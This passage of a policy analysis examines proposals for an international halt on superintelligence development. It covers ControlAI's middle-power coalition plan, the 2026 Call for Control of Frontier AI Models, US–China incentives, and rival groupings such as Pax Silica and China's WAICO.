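1. **Trade restrictions.** Members stop supplying AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
2. **Penalties for crossing red lines.** The agreement defines in advance which kinds of AI research are too dangerous and what the response will be. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
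3. **Self-defence.** Members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right to use force.

All members would impose each penalty together, so an outsider would know what to expect, and its retaliation would fall on the whole coalition instead of one exposed member. This is a sensible approach because governments usually apply sanctions slowly and unevenly. The claim of self-defence has the same legal weakness as the "protective actions" in the MIRI draft.

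ControlAI expects each new member to make the trade restrictions more costly for outsiders, until even a superpower would do better by joining. The first superpower to join could badly weaken the other, and the last holdout would face economic isolation.

### Which countries add up to 20%

The rich democracies easily meet the GDP condition but have too few people. The shares below use International Monetary Fund estimates of 2025 GDP at market exchange rates and United Nations estimates of 2025 population.

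| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same, plus India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The same without India, plus Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria | 34% | 18% | No |
| The same without India, plus Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh | 34% | 20% | Yes, just |

The rich democracies would meet the population condition if India joined them. Without India, they would need several large developing countries, and even Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria together would leave them about 150 million people short. The condition therefore prevents rich countries from starting alone, which should make the agreement more legitimate. It also gives large developing countries a strong bargaining position, so they could reasonably ask for money or computing power in return for joining,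 much as India and China asked for money to join the ozone treaty.

The condition is a poor measure of power over AI, however. India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico and Australia have about 21% of world GDP and 26% of world population. They could bring the agreement into force without the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, but their ban on exporting AI hardware would achieve very little. Also requiring a minimum share of world chip and chip-equipment production would fix this, but it might give the Dutch or Taiwanese government something close to a veto.

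A coalition with only the 20% of world GDP that the plan requires would also be much smaller than its opponents, since the United States and China together produce about 43%. MIRI argues that a coalition can deter outsiders without worldwide adoption if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have most of the factories, but American companies design the chips and run the largest cloud services.

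### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Middle powers have already tried a much milder version of this. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, gathered signatures for a joint statement on frontier AI. Støre said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal story.

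*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the Finnish presidency, asks companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

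The statement is not binding. It creates no agency, sets no thresholds and leaves the details to later negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's Greek report *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Yet several technology leaders, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had called for slower development earlier that month, The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

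The list of 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **EU members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Elsewhere in Europe:** Iceland, Moldova and Norway
- **Other regions:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

Finland appears twice because both its president and its prime minister signed, which may be why some reports refer to 22 countries. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. France was also missing from the Finnish list, and on 23 September InfoCom still listed it as a non-signatory, along with Italy and Poland. Other leaders can still sign the statement.

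The 20 countries have about 15% of world GDP and 6% of world population, so they would meet neither of ControlAI's conditions. If the Commission's signature counted for the whole EU, the figures would be 25% and 9%. But only eight of the EU's 27 governments signed, and EU sanctions need the consent of all 27. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

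Some signatories had also just endorsed nearly the opposite. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that the whole G20 backed the American Carolina Principles earlier in September. These guidelines advise governments against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey belong to the G20 and signed the Call within weeks. The two texts don't strictly conflict, since a country could oppose new domestic regulators and still want an international institution. Still, the overlap suggests that endorsing either one required very little of a government.

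The Call may be more useful as a first step towards common testing. Most of the governments pushing for global safeguards buy AI rather than host its leading developers, as Reporter.gr notes, and buyers can set conditions. If the EU and the other signatories all required independent tests before deployment, an American company would have to comply or lose access to a quarter of the world economy. On 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a declaration in Paris. The signatories promised to check whether the strongest models can do dangerous things and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

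One possible next step is a UN institution resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stubb would like this, but he has left its form open so that governments wary of the UN won't stay away. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Britain didn't sign the Call, but Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. He would have to persuade the G20's members, who have just accepted the Carolina Principles.

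Stubb hopes the United States and China will eventually join, but the Call includes no penalty for staying out. It therefore doesn't test ControlAI's main claim, that middle powers can change a superpower's decision. But it shows that about twenty governments will publicly criticise current AI oversight despite American opposition, as long as they aren't asked to give up trade or AI.

### Whether a superpower would join before its rival

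If China joined ControlAI's coalition before the United States, the United States would lose access to Chinese minerals and the Chinese market, as well as whatever the coalition already withheld. But it would also no longer face its only close competitor, because China would have stopped developing frontier AI. The plan works only if the added pressure on the United States outweighs the benefit of having no serious rival.

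In Aarne and Petrie's example, where an agreement is worth 1 and winning the race is worth 1.5, a state should give up the race if its chance of winning is below 74%. As a rough estimate, if the United States were the only capable state outside the coalition, the coalition would need more than a 26% chance of stopping the American project for the United States to be better off giving up.

Economic penalties would make this easier even if they didn't stop the project. If isolation cost the United States the equivalent of 0.2, the coalition would need only about an 11% chance of stopping the project. If American leaders instead thought winning was worth three times as much as an agreement, the coalition would need a 63% chance without the penalties, or 56% with them.

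China's choice is easier. If it has a 20% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.27 to it, compared with 1 for an agreement. By going first, China would give up its chance of winning, but it would get the agreement if the United States then joined or failed. It should therefore go first if it thinks the chance of either happening is above 27%. This assumes that being left behind is equally bad for China whether or not it had raced.

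China also sounds more willing. It didn't sign the Call, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that governments should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework", according to The Irish Times. Requiring consensus would give China a veto, so Fu's statement is weak evidence that China would accept penalties or limits it didn't like.

If the United States joined first, it could do China much more damage. China would lose the American chips it still gets and the computing power it rents abroad, and Huawei could not soon replace them. But as the leader, the United States has less reason to go first. In the same example, racing with an 80% chance of winning is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than an agreement. Trump gave a similar reason for his lack of interest in AI cooperation with Xi: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

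The coalition might change that calculation by narrowing the American lead. Its embargo would probably slow the United States more than China, because China has already lost many of the foreign supplies that Nvidia still depends on. If the embargo pushed the American chance of winning below the 74% threshold, joining would become the better choice. But American leaders might see the embargo as an attack by allies on China's behalf and try to break up the coalition before considering its terms.

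### Pressure from Washington and the cost of going first

Critics of the plan point out that the United States could deal with the coalition's members separately. It could offer one lower tariffs, threaten to withdraw military protection from another, and give a third early access to a new model. Sharing the losses from retaliation helps little against this, because the government under pressure can accept a private deal and leave the others to bear them.

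The United States used some of this power over AI in 2026. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. French President Emmanuel Macron called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an AP report in Newsday. The administration also stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only in October, CNA reported. Whatever the reason for the block, it shows that Washington can easily withhold something even a close ally badly needs.

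ControlAI accepted that this was a good objection and said it hadn't had time to address it in the first version. It suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would discourage defection, but they would also discourage governments from signing, especially those that already expected American pressure.

Their better reply is that the coalition needs governments that believe in the danger. A leader who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone, or leave one superpower in permanent control of the world, won't abandon the agreement in exchange for lower tariffs. This may well be right, but then the plan depends on convincing those governments first. The Call is not encouraging on this point. Its organisers left out a slowdown, and InfoCom reports that Stubb said he and Støre don't take a doom-laden view of AI.

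Early members would also face the largest losses. When the agreement took effect, the United States and China would both be outside it, so members would have to restrict imports of AI services from the two countries with almost all the leading models. A company in Munich or Seoul might lose access to a model that its American competitor could still use. Members that make chips or chipmaking equipment would also lose sales, while countries such as Spain and Nigeria have few such sales to lose. The 20% condition protects a government from being the only member, but it doesn't compensate the members whose companies would lose the most. A shared fund, like the one in the ozone treaty, would spread the losses more fairly.

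The most serious problem is timing. A superpower that expects to build superintelligence within two to five years may accept enormous economic losses for the chance to win. Trade restrictions would also work slowly, since even withholding ASML's maintenance might take a year or more to hurt production of Nvidia's chips. Restrictions could be enough if superintelligence were ten years away, but they would be of little use in the last year before it was built.

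ControlAI agrees that early adoption matters and that even complete isolation might fail later. One author replied that this is why the plan includes self-defence. The economic measures might slow the superpowers' projects and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which the author thinks would have a good chance of working.

This part of the plan is hard to believe. Among the rich democracies in the table, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. Germany, Japan and South Korea host American troops and rely on American protection. China would also be a target if it kept developing AI, and a strike on either superpower could start a nuclear war. American leaders would probably assume their allies would never carry out the threat.

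### "US-led or bust"

One critic told ControlAI that an international ban would be "US-led or bust". The critic thought Britain, Canada and the EU were very unlikely to persuade Washington by setting an example, and that most people in Congress who think about the EU's AI Act view it with derision. The critic said a middle-power coalition might be a reasonable third choice, but that ControlAI should put at least 90% of its growth into the United States.

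ControlAI's representative replied that two or three highly motivated middle powers could still help a great deal by building public support or starting negotiations that the United States later took over. ControlAI wants to try in many countries because nobody knows which governments will champion a ban. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since ControlAI already assumed that it would spend 60% of its advertising money in the United States and expand its policy staff most there.

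ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also gives the United States the leading role in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter everyone else. He notes that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits on superintelligence. Their support is a promising base for a campaign, but it does not commit their governments to an embargo against the United States.

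The critic is right that middle powers could not make a halt hold without the United States. They would be trying to restrain the country with most of the world's AI computing power, and the plan itself depends on Washington eventually joining. But a US president who came to fear superintelligence could act sooner if other governments had already agreed on a text, trained inspectors and written export rules. Middle powers can do most of that work now without threatening anyone.

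### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

Forethought recommends that middle powers take something close to the Vassal's Wager, but on better terms. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and run it in American data centres, which could give the United States overwhelming economic and military power. It illustrates this with a world in which the United States produces 99% of global GDP. But the United States can't be sure of beating China without chips and equipment from its allies. Forethought thinks Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should use this leverage to obtain guarantees while they still have it.

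Seeking guarantees from the United States is much easier for its allies than confronting both superpowers, and they could begin with the supply agreements they already have. But the guarantees would be hard to enforce. Once the United States had superintelligence, it would need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals less, and its allies would have little left to withhold. The June restriction on foreign users also shows how quickly a government can change who gets access to AI.

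*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading United States could reassure countries that feared it. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide a model's behaviour and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. Allies could ask for such measures while the United States still needed their help, and deliver that help in stages so that they could stop if it broke its word. A future government that controlled the models could probably still rewrite the rules.

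The effects on a later agreement would be mostly bad. Allied help would make the United States more likely to win, and an agreement would then be less attractive to it as the leader. China would also have reason to treat the allies as part of the American project when they later offered to mediate or inspect.

Allies could avoid some of this by asking for a different guarantee. They could make their help conditional on American companies accepting inspections, or on Washington offering China a verified pause once the American lead reached an agreed size. The bargain would then prepare for an agreement instead of replacing it. Either condition would be hard to enforce for the reasons above, but chip suppliers have more influence over the American government now than they are likely to have after the race.

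### Building frontier models together

Middle powers could also pool their money and researchers to build frontier AI of their own. Researchers at Oxford set out a blueprint for joint development in 2025, and the European Council on Foreign Relations has considered the same approach. Supporters worry that a country without such models would bear the risks of AI while depending on a foreign government for its benefits. If frontier AI becomes as necessary to an economy as electricity, the supplier could demand almost anything in exchange for access.

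Middle powers could afford a serious attempt. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea have a combined GDP of about $35 trillion, and 0.1% of that would be $35 billion a year. At Horinger's price, this would pay for five data centres of that size. It is still less than a twentieth of what Goldman Sachs projected big American cloud companies would spend in 2026. The project could probably produce strong models some months behind the frontier, but it would be unlikely to take the lead and would need American permission to buy Nvidia's chips.

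A joint laboratory would also need customers. Brookings suggests that middle powers make binding, reciprocal commitments to buy from each other's AI companies, which would give those companies steady revenue and data from real use. Governments could make these commitments inside American-led groups such as Pax Silica where their interests matched those of the United States, and separately where they needed independence. Starting with purchases would cost less than starting with a giant laboratory, and the purchases would be useful even if the laboratory's models never reached the frontier.

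Joint development would complicate a later halt by adding another state or group able to break it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that coordination becomes harder as AI development spreads, because negotiators have more parties to satisfy. In the earlier example of capable states that must trust one another, each state needs only 17% confidence in a single rival, but 41% confidence in each of two rivals.

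However, without a joint programme, Britain, France and Japan might each build a frontier programme. The United States would then face four rivals, including China, and the confidence it needed in each would rise to 64%. A joint programme would be easier to include in an agreement than three national ones. It would also have inspectors and staff from several countries from the start, so its members would find it hard to hide a dangerous project from each other.

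The joint laboratory could have a role in a later agreement. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would ban the largest training runs everywhere except in an international laboratory, and this one would already have shared ownership. But it would exceed MIRI's limit on training almost as soon as it opened. Its founders would have to write into its charter what kind of agreement would make them stop, before its staff and investors had reason to resist.

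## India and the states courted by rival groupings

India's engineers would help a joint middle-power laboratory a lot. ControlAI's treaty would also have trouble meeting its population condition without India, which has about 18% of the world's people, but that is only because of how ControlAI wrote the condition. India passes the influence test if its decision to join an agreement or stay out would lead other governments to do the same.

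### What India has to offer

India is one of the largest markets for American AI. In February 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week, more than in any country except the United States. India also has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, though most work for foreign companies. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, lists these designers and India's capacity to process critical minerals as its contributions to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. Neither is a choke point. If India told its designers to stop work, Nvidia and its rivals would lose time but could hire elsewhere.

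Indian models are well behind the frontier. Sarvam AI, a Bangalore company, launched a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026, about a fifth the size of the one Huawei trained on its own chips. By the end of 2025, the Indian government was offering researchers and startups subsidised use of about 38,000 AI chips. If all of these matched Nvidia's H100 and worked as one cluster, they would reach MIRI's training cap in about nine hours and California's frontier threshold in about 38 days. But many are weaker, and several companies run them in different places. American companies are building much bigger data centres in India, but the US government has considerable power over the chips inside.

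India's diplomatic standing is harder to measure. In February 2026 India became the first developing country to host one of the AI summits that Britain had begun in 2023. The United States had refused to sign the final statement of the previous summit, in Paris. It signed the one in New Delhi, as did China and more than 80 other governments.

India got both powers to sign the declaration by asking for very little. The text calls for trustworthy AI and wider access to it, all on a voluntary basis. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation used the same summit to argue against global governance of AI. India can therefore convene rivals, but the summit did not show that it can persuade them to accept limits.

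India doesn't seem to want limits either. Its national guidelines of November 2025 favour innovation over restraint and rely mostly on existing laws. The Tribune notes that India has consistently argued abroad that AI rules must not freeze the gap in capability between countries. A halt at today's frontier would freeze that gap. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, and a 2008 waiver let it buy nuclear fuel anyway, so its diplomats have some reason to think that refusing benefits India.

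MIRI's draft is less unequal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would bind the superpowers too. But the United States and China would initially run its council, and their companies would still have the best models. India would probably ask for a seat on the council, guaranteed computing power, or both.

### Whether an agreement would fail without India

An agreement would fail without India if India could break it from outside, or if enough important states followed India in staying out.

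Neither applies to an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. But India needs its own channel with Pakistan, since both have nuclear weapons and could misread each other's accidents. In March 2022 India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake and took two days to admit it publicly, even though the two armies have a hotline. An AI system that attacked a Pakistani power grid from India could cause similar confusion, and clearing it up through an American channel to China would be slow.

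Common testing standards can also work without India. Few developers would release an untested model only in India, because a company that also sells in Europe or the United States would have to run the tests anyway. India's absence would still make the tests worse. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Marathi or Tamil, and Indian testers are the best people to find such failures.

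A halt is more difficult. India passes the capability test for a cap as low as MIRI's, as do dozens of other states, but it would be unlikely to train superintelligence soon. Chip suppliers that had joined could refuse to sell India new hardware. But after two more years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, the 38,000 chips it already has could do the work that takes about 340,000 today. Researchers could also move to Bangalore to escape bans at home.

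A halt could therefore begin without India, but it would become less secure each year unless India at least accepted inspections and limits on research. India could accept these through a side agreement if it found full membership humiliating.

The evidence that other states would stay out of an agreement because India did is rather weak. Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for that reason, but the other governments that opposed the text or abstained in 1968 all eventually joined. More recently, seven of the ten confirmed members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, joined China's new AI organisation. India, which hosted the group's summit this year, did not join, nor did Egypt or the United Arab Emirates.

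This doesn't settle the question, because India hasn't publicly asked anyone to stay out of China's organisation. If India campaigned against a halt as a plan to keep poor countries behind, it might well persuade some governments. Few of those countries would have frontier developers, but the halt's members would need help from their police and customs officers. India's support would also be valuable, because those governments would find it much harder to dismiss a halt backed by India as a superpower scheme.

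### Pax Silica

The United States has already recruited India to Pax Silica, a grouping with a different purpose. Its founding members wanted to depend less on suppliers that could cut them off, by which they mostly meant China. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, records that seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India signed in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories.

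The European Union, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica in June. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said the group grew out of a need for something more agile than the G7 or G20, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), a Paraguayan report. The group covers more of the AI supply chain than the G7 does, as it includes South Korea and the Netherlands. India adds population. By United Nations estimates, more than half the people in the member states live there, even counting the whole EU.

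At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI's opportunities. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation", investment and joint exports of AI technology, but does not address dangerous capabilities.

On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries in full, the signatories say they want to protect sensitive technology, including materials and know-how, whose theft would give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. They also want to protect the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, power systems and data networks.

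The signatories also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of AI itself. The last is the closest Pax Silica comes to addressing AI safety, and it could mean only protecting models from theft. Participants discussed what the groups might produce within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

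The declaration is not binding and provides no money, as the Italian site Key4biz points out in *Prende vita la "dichiarazione di San Francisco" sulla corsa all'AI*. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system that would use cryptography to verify cargo, starting in Panama. A halt would need a similar system to track chips.

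Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission may also sign. Helberg told the Financial Times that they would do so the following week, Anews reported, but they seem to have missed that date. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a hostile article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted only the United States and nine partners. It is unclear whether any of the four signed in the days after that.

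European governments had already objected to the draft. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists their complaints as vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible limits on the EU's freedom to make its own rules. The last complaint matters most here because the EU has the strictest AI law of any large market, and Washington could use a working group on "pro-innovation" policy to press it to relax that law.

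### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation

China's group, WAICO, is a formal international organisation that any state may join. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Eight more signed later, including Iran and Vietnam. The agreement sets up a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards.

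SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. UN figures suggest the population share is about 40%, with more than two-fifths of those people living in China. The members' technical strength is even more concentrated. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) found only three founders besides China in the top 30 of Tortoise Media's Global AI Index: Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th). Malaysia is also the world's fourth-largest net exporter of AI hardware, which makes it one of the few members whose cooperation a chip embargo would need.

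The organisation's first priority is to help developing countries use AI. It will also match suppliers with buyers and support the UN's work. Global Times reports that China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, and has promised 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. For a government such as Zambia's or Laos's, these are more immediate benefits than a promise to prevent superintelligence.

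China's group has more formal structure than the American one, since it has a council that could in principle adopt rules. Its stated aims include safe and fair AI, but it has no cap on training and no inspectors. Neither grouping limits frontier AI, so a member of either can train as large a model as it likes. Membership is therefore evidence of whom a government wants to work with, but it gives very little indication of whether that government would limit AI development.

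### Who has joined what

The table compares 16 states. The Pax Silica column uses Starr's July list, and the column for China's organisation uses SESEC's list of 37. The remaining columns show which states signed the San Francisco Declaration and the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and which belong to the international network of testing bodies.

| State | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | China's AI organisation | Call for Control | Testing network |
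|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Expected, unconfirmed | No | Yes | Through the EU |
| Netherlands | Yes | Expected, unconfirmed | No | Yes | Through the EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
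| Singapore | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Taiwan was on neither group's list.

Some countries cooperate across the rival camps. Kenya belongs to China's organisation and tests models alongside the United States, and states from both groups signed the Call. But Pax Silica includes nearly every country with leverage over chips, while China's group includes several of the largest developing countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil. An agreement that needed both export controls and wide consent would need substantial support from both groups.

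### How competition raises the price

A country can ask for more when two powers want it to join their groups. Suppose a country's minerals are worth $5 billion to the United States and $3 billion to China, and that joining either group costs the country $1 billion. If only the United States were interested, an offer slightly above $1 billion might be enough. If China were bidding too, the United States would have to offer more than $3 billion.

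Southeast Asian governments have been bargaining in roughly this way. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia each signed a trade agreement with the United States covering critical minerals, Simanjuntak notes, but none joined Pax Silica. All three then became founders of China's organisation. Indonesia's economic minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said the two groups were "not necessarily at odds". The Philippines joined Pax Silica under an arrangement that included a 4,000-acre industrial zone. Nobody can tell what any of these countries would have received without the rivalry, but they have clearly avoided giving either power everything it wanted.

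Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian countries might get more by negotiating together, including a guarantee of notice before Washington restricts access to the best American models. She doubts they will negotiate as a group. The Philippines and Indonesia have most of the region's critical minerals, so they have the most reason to make separate deals.

After the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, India sought reassurance that it wouldn't happen again. Washington has since reversed the restriction, but India, a Pax Silica member with 1.4 billion people, evidently couldn't take access for granted. China may not be a safer supplier, because Beijing is considering its own limits on foreign access to leading Chinese models, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

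This bidding has two drawbacks for a common agreement. If the United States and China joined the same agreement and stopped competing, the price of the country in the example might fall from $3 billion back towards $1 billion, so governments that profit from the rivalry have reason to be reluctant to end it. The founders could make up the difference with aid, but they would then be paying for something the country used to get for its alignment alone.

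The other drawback is that the rivals often court partners by offering chips, data centres and trained engineers, which make those partners better able to break a halt later. The American or Chinese government could win the competition for members and still have to worry about states with greater AI capabilities.

### Kazakhstan and the letter

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. It has large reserves of critical minerals, borders both Russia and China, and has long tried to stay on good terms with everyone. Xinhua Silk Road reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had publicly said Kazakhstan should support China's proposed organisation and help prepare it. The United States still welcomed Kazakhstan to Pax Silica in June 2026, and Kazakhstan signed up to China's organisation in Shanghai a month later.

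In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. The draft said that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It didn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not have it both ways. Reuters could not find out when the department would send the letter or whether the wording might change.

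The threat looks fairly weak. An expelled member would lose a place in a non-binding group whose fund may have no money yet. Membership also doesn't guarantee easier access to American chips. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the next day Washington announced that advanced chips going to Singapore would need licences. The threat in the letter would be much stronger if loyal members got chips freely and others did not.

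The warning may also be aimed at countries that haven't yet joined China's group. Of the 35 governments on the list, only Kazakhstan is known to have joined, and it is easier to warn a government before it signs than after. According to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026), the EU had received no formal invitation from China's organisation by late October, so it has little to decide.

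If Washington did enforce the rule, it could lock states into camps before anyone had drafted a common agreement. A government that picks the American side may build industrial zones for American companies, write its customs rules around American software and train its engineers on American models. Each of these would make switching sides harder. Its officials may also come to see the other camp's proposals as tricks. A middle-power coalition of the kind ControlAI wants would suffer most, because it would need members from both sides and could not offer them either superpower's protection.

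The Cold War suggests that rival groupings are less of an obstacle to an agreement when their leaders both support it. The United States and the Soviet Union each brought allies into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and West Germany joined despite serious doubts. If Washington and Beijing wanted a halt, they could recruit other states through Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation respectively, which might be faster than approaching 60 governments separately.

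Dividing countries into camps can help produce a global agreement only if the camps' leaders want one, and the American government does not. A State Department official said in June that the United States opposed global frameworks for AI but saw possible benefits in working with partners on some harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). For now, then, dividing countries does harm without a clear prospect of an agreement. The United States would lose little by letting Kazakhstan stay in both groups, and a government that belongs to both could be a useful host for talks between them.

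### Russia and the Gulf states

Russia joined China's organisation as a founding member. Starr notes that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told reporters Russia hoped to promote its AI abroad. Russia's influence over AI membership is probably limited to Belarus and a few other close partners. It matters more to enforcement, because it can veto any penalty that members try to impose through the UN Security Council and has a lot of practice at buying restricted goods through third countries. A halt could start without Russia, but members would want to hold China responsible for any chips that crossed its border into Russia.

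The Gulf states have joined different groups. The Emirates and Qatar are in Pax Silica and signed in San Francisco, while Oman is in China's group. Bahrain signed the June statement without becoming a full member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Saudi Arabia is on neither group's membership list. Few other governments would follow any of these states into or out of an agreement. The Gulf states matter mainly because they could rent large data centres to outsiders.

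American control over the courted states' chips gives members of an agreement a way to monitor AI training there. In February the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. It offered the design as a model for other Pax Silica countries. G42 wants to reassure Washington so that it can keep buying chips, and the system would check for uses the United States has forbidden, not for training runs above an agreed size. But inspectors enforcing a cap on training runs would need much of the same information, which G42 has offered to provide.
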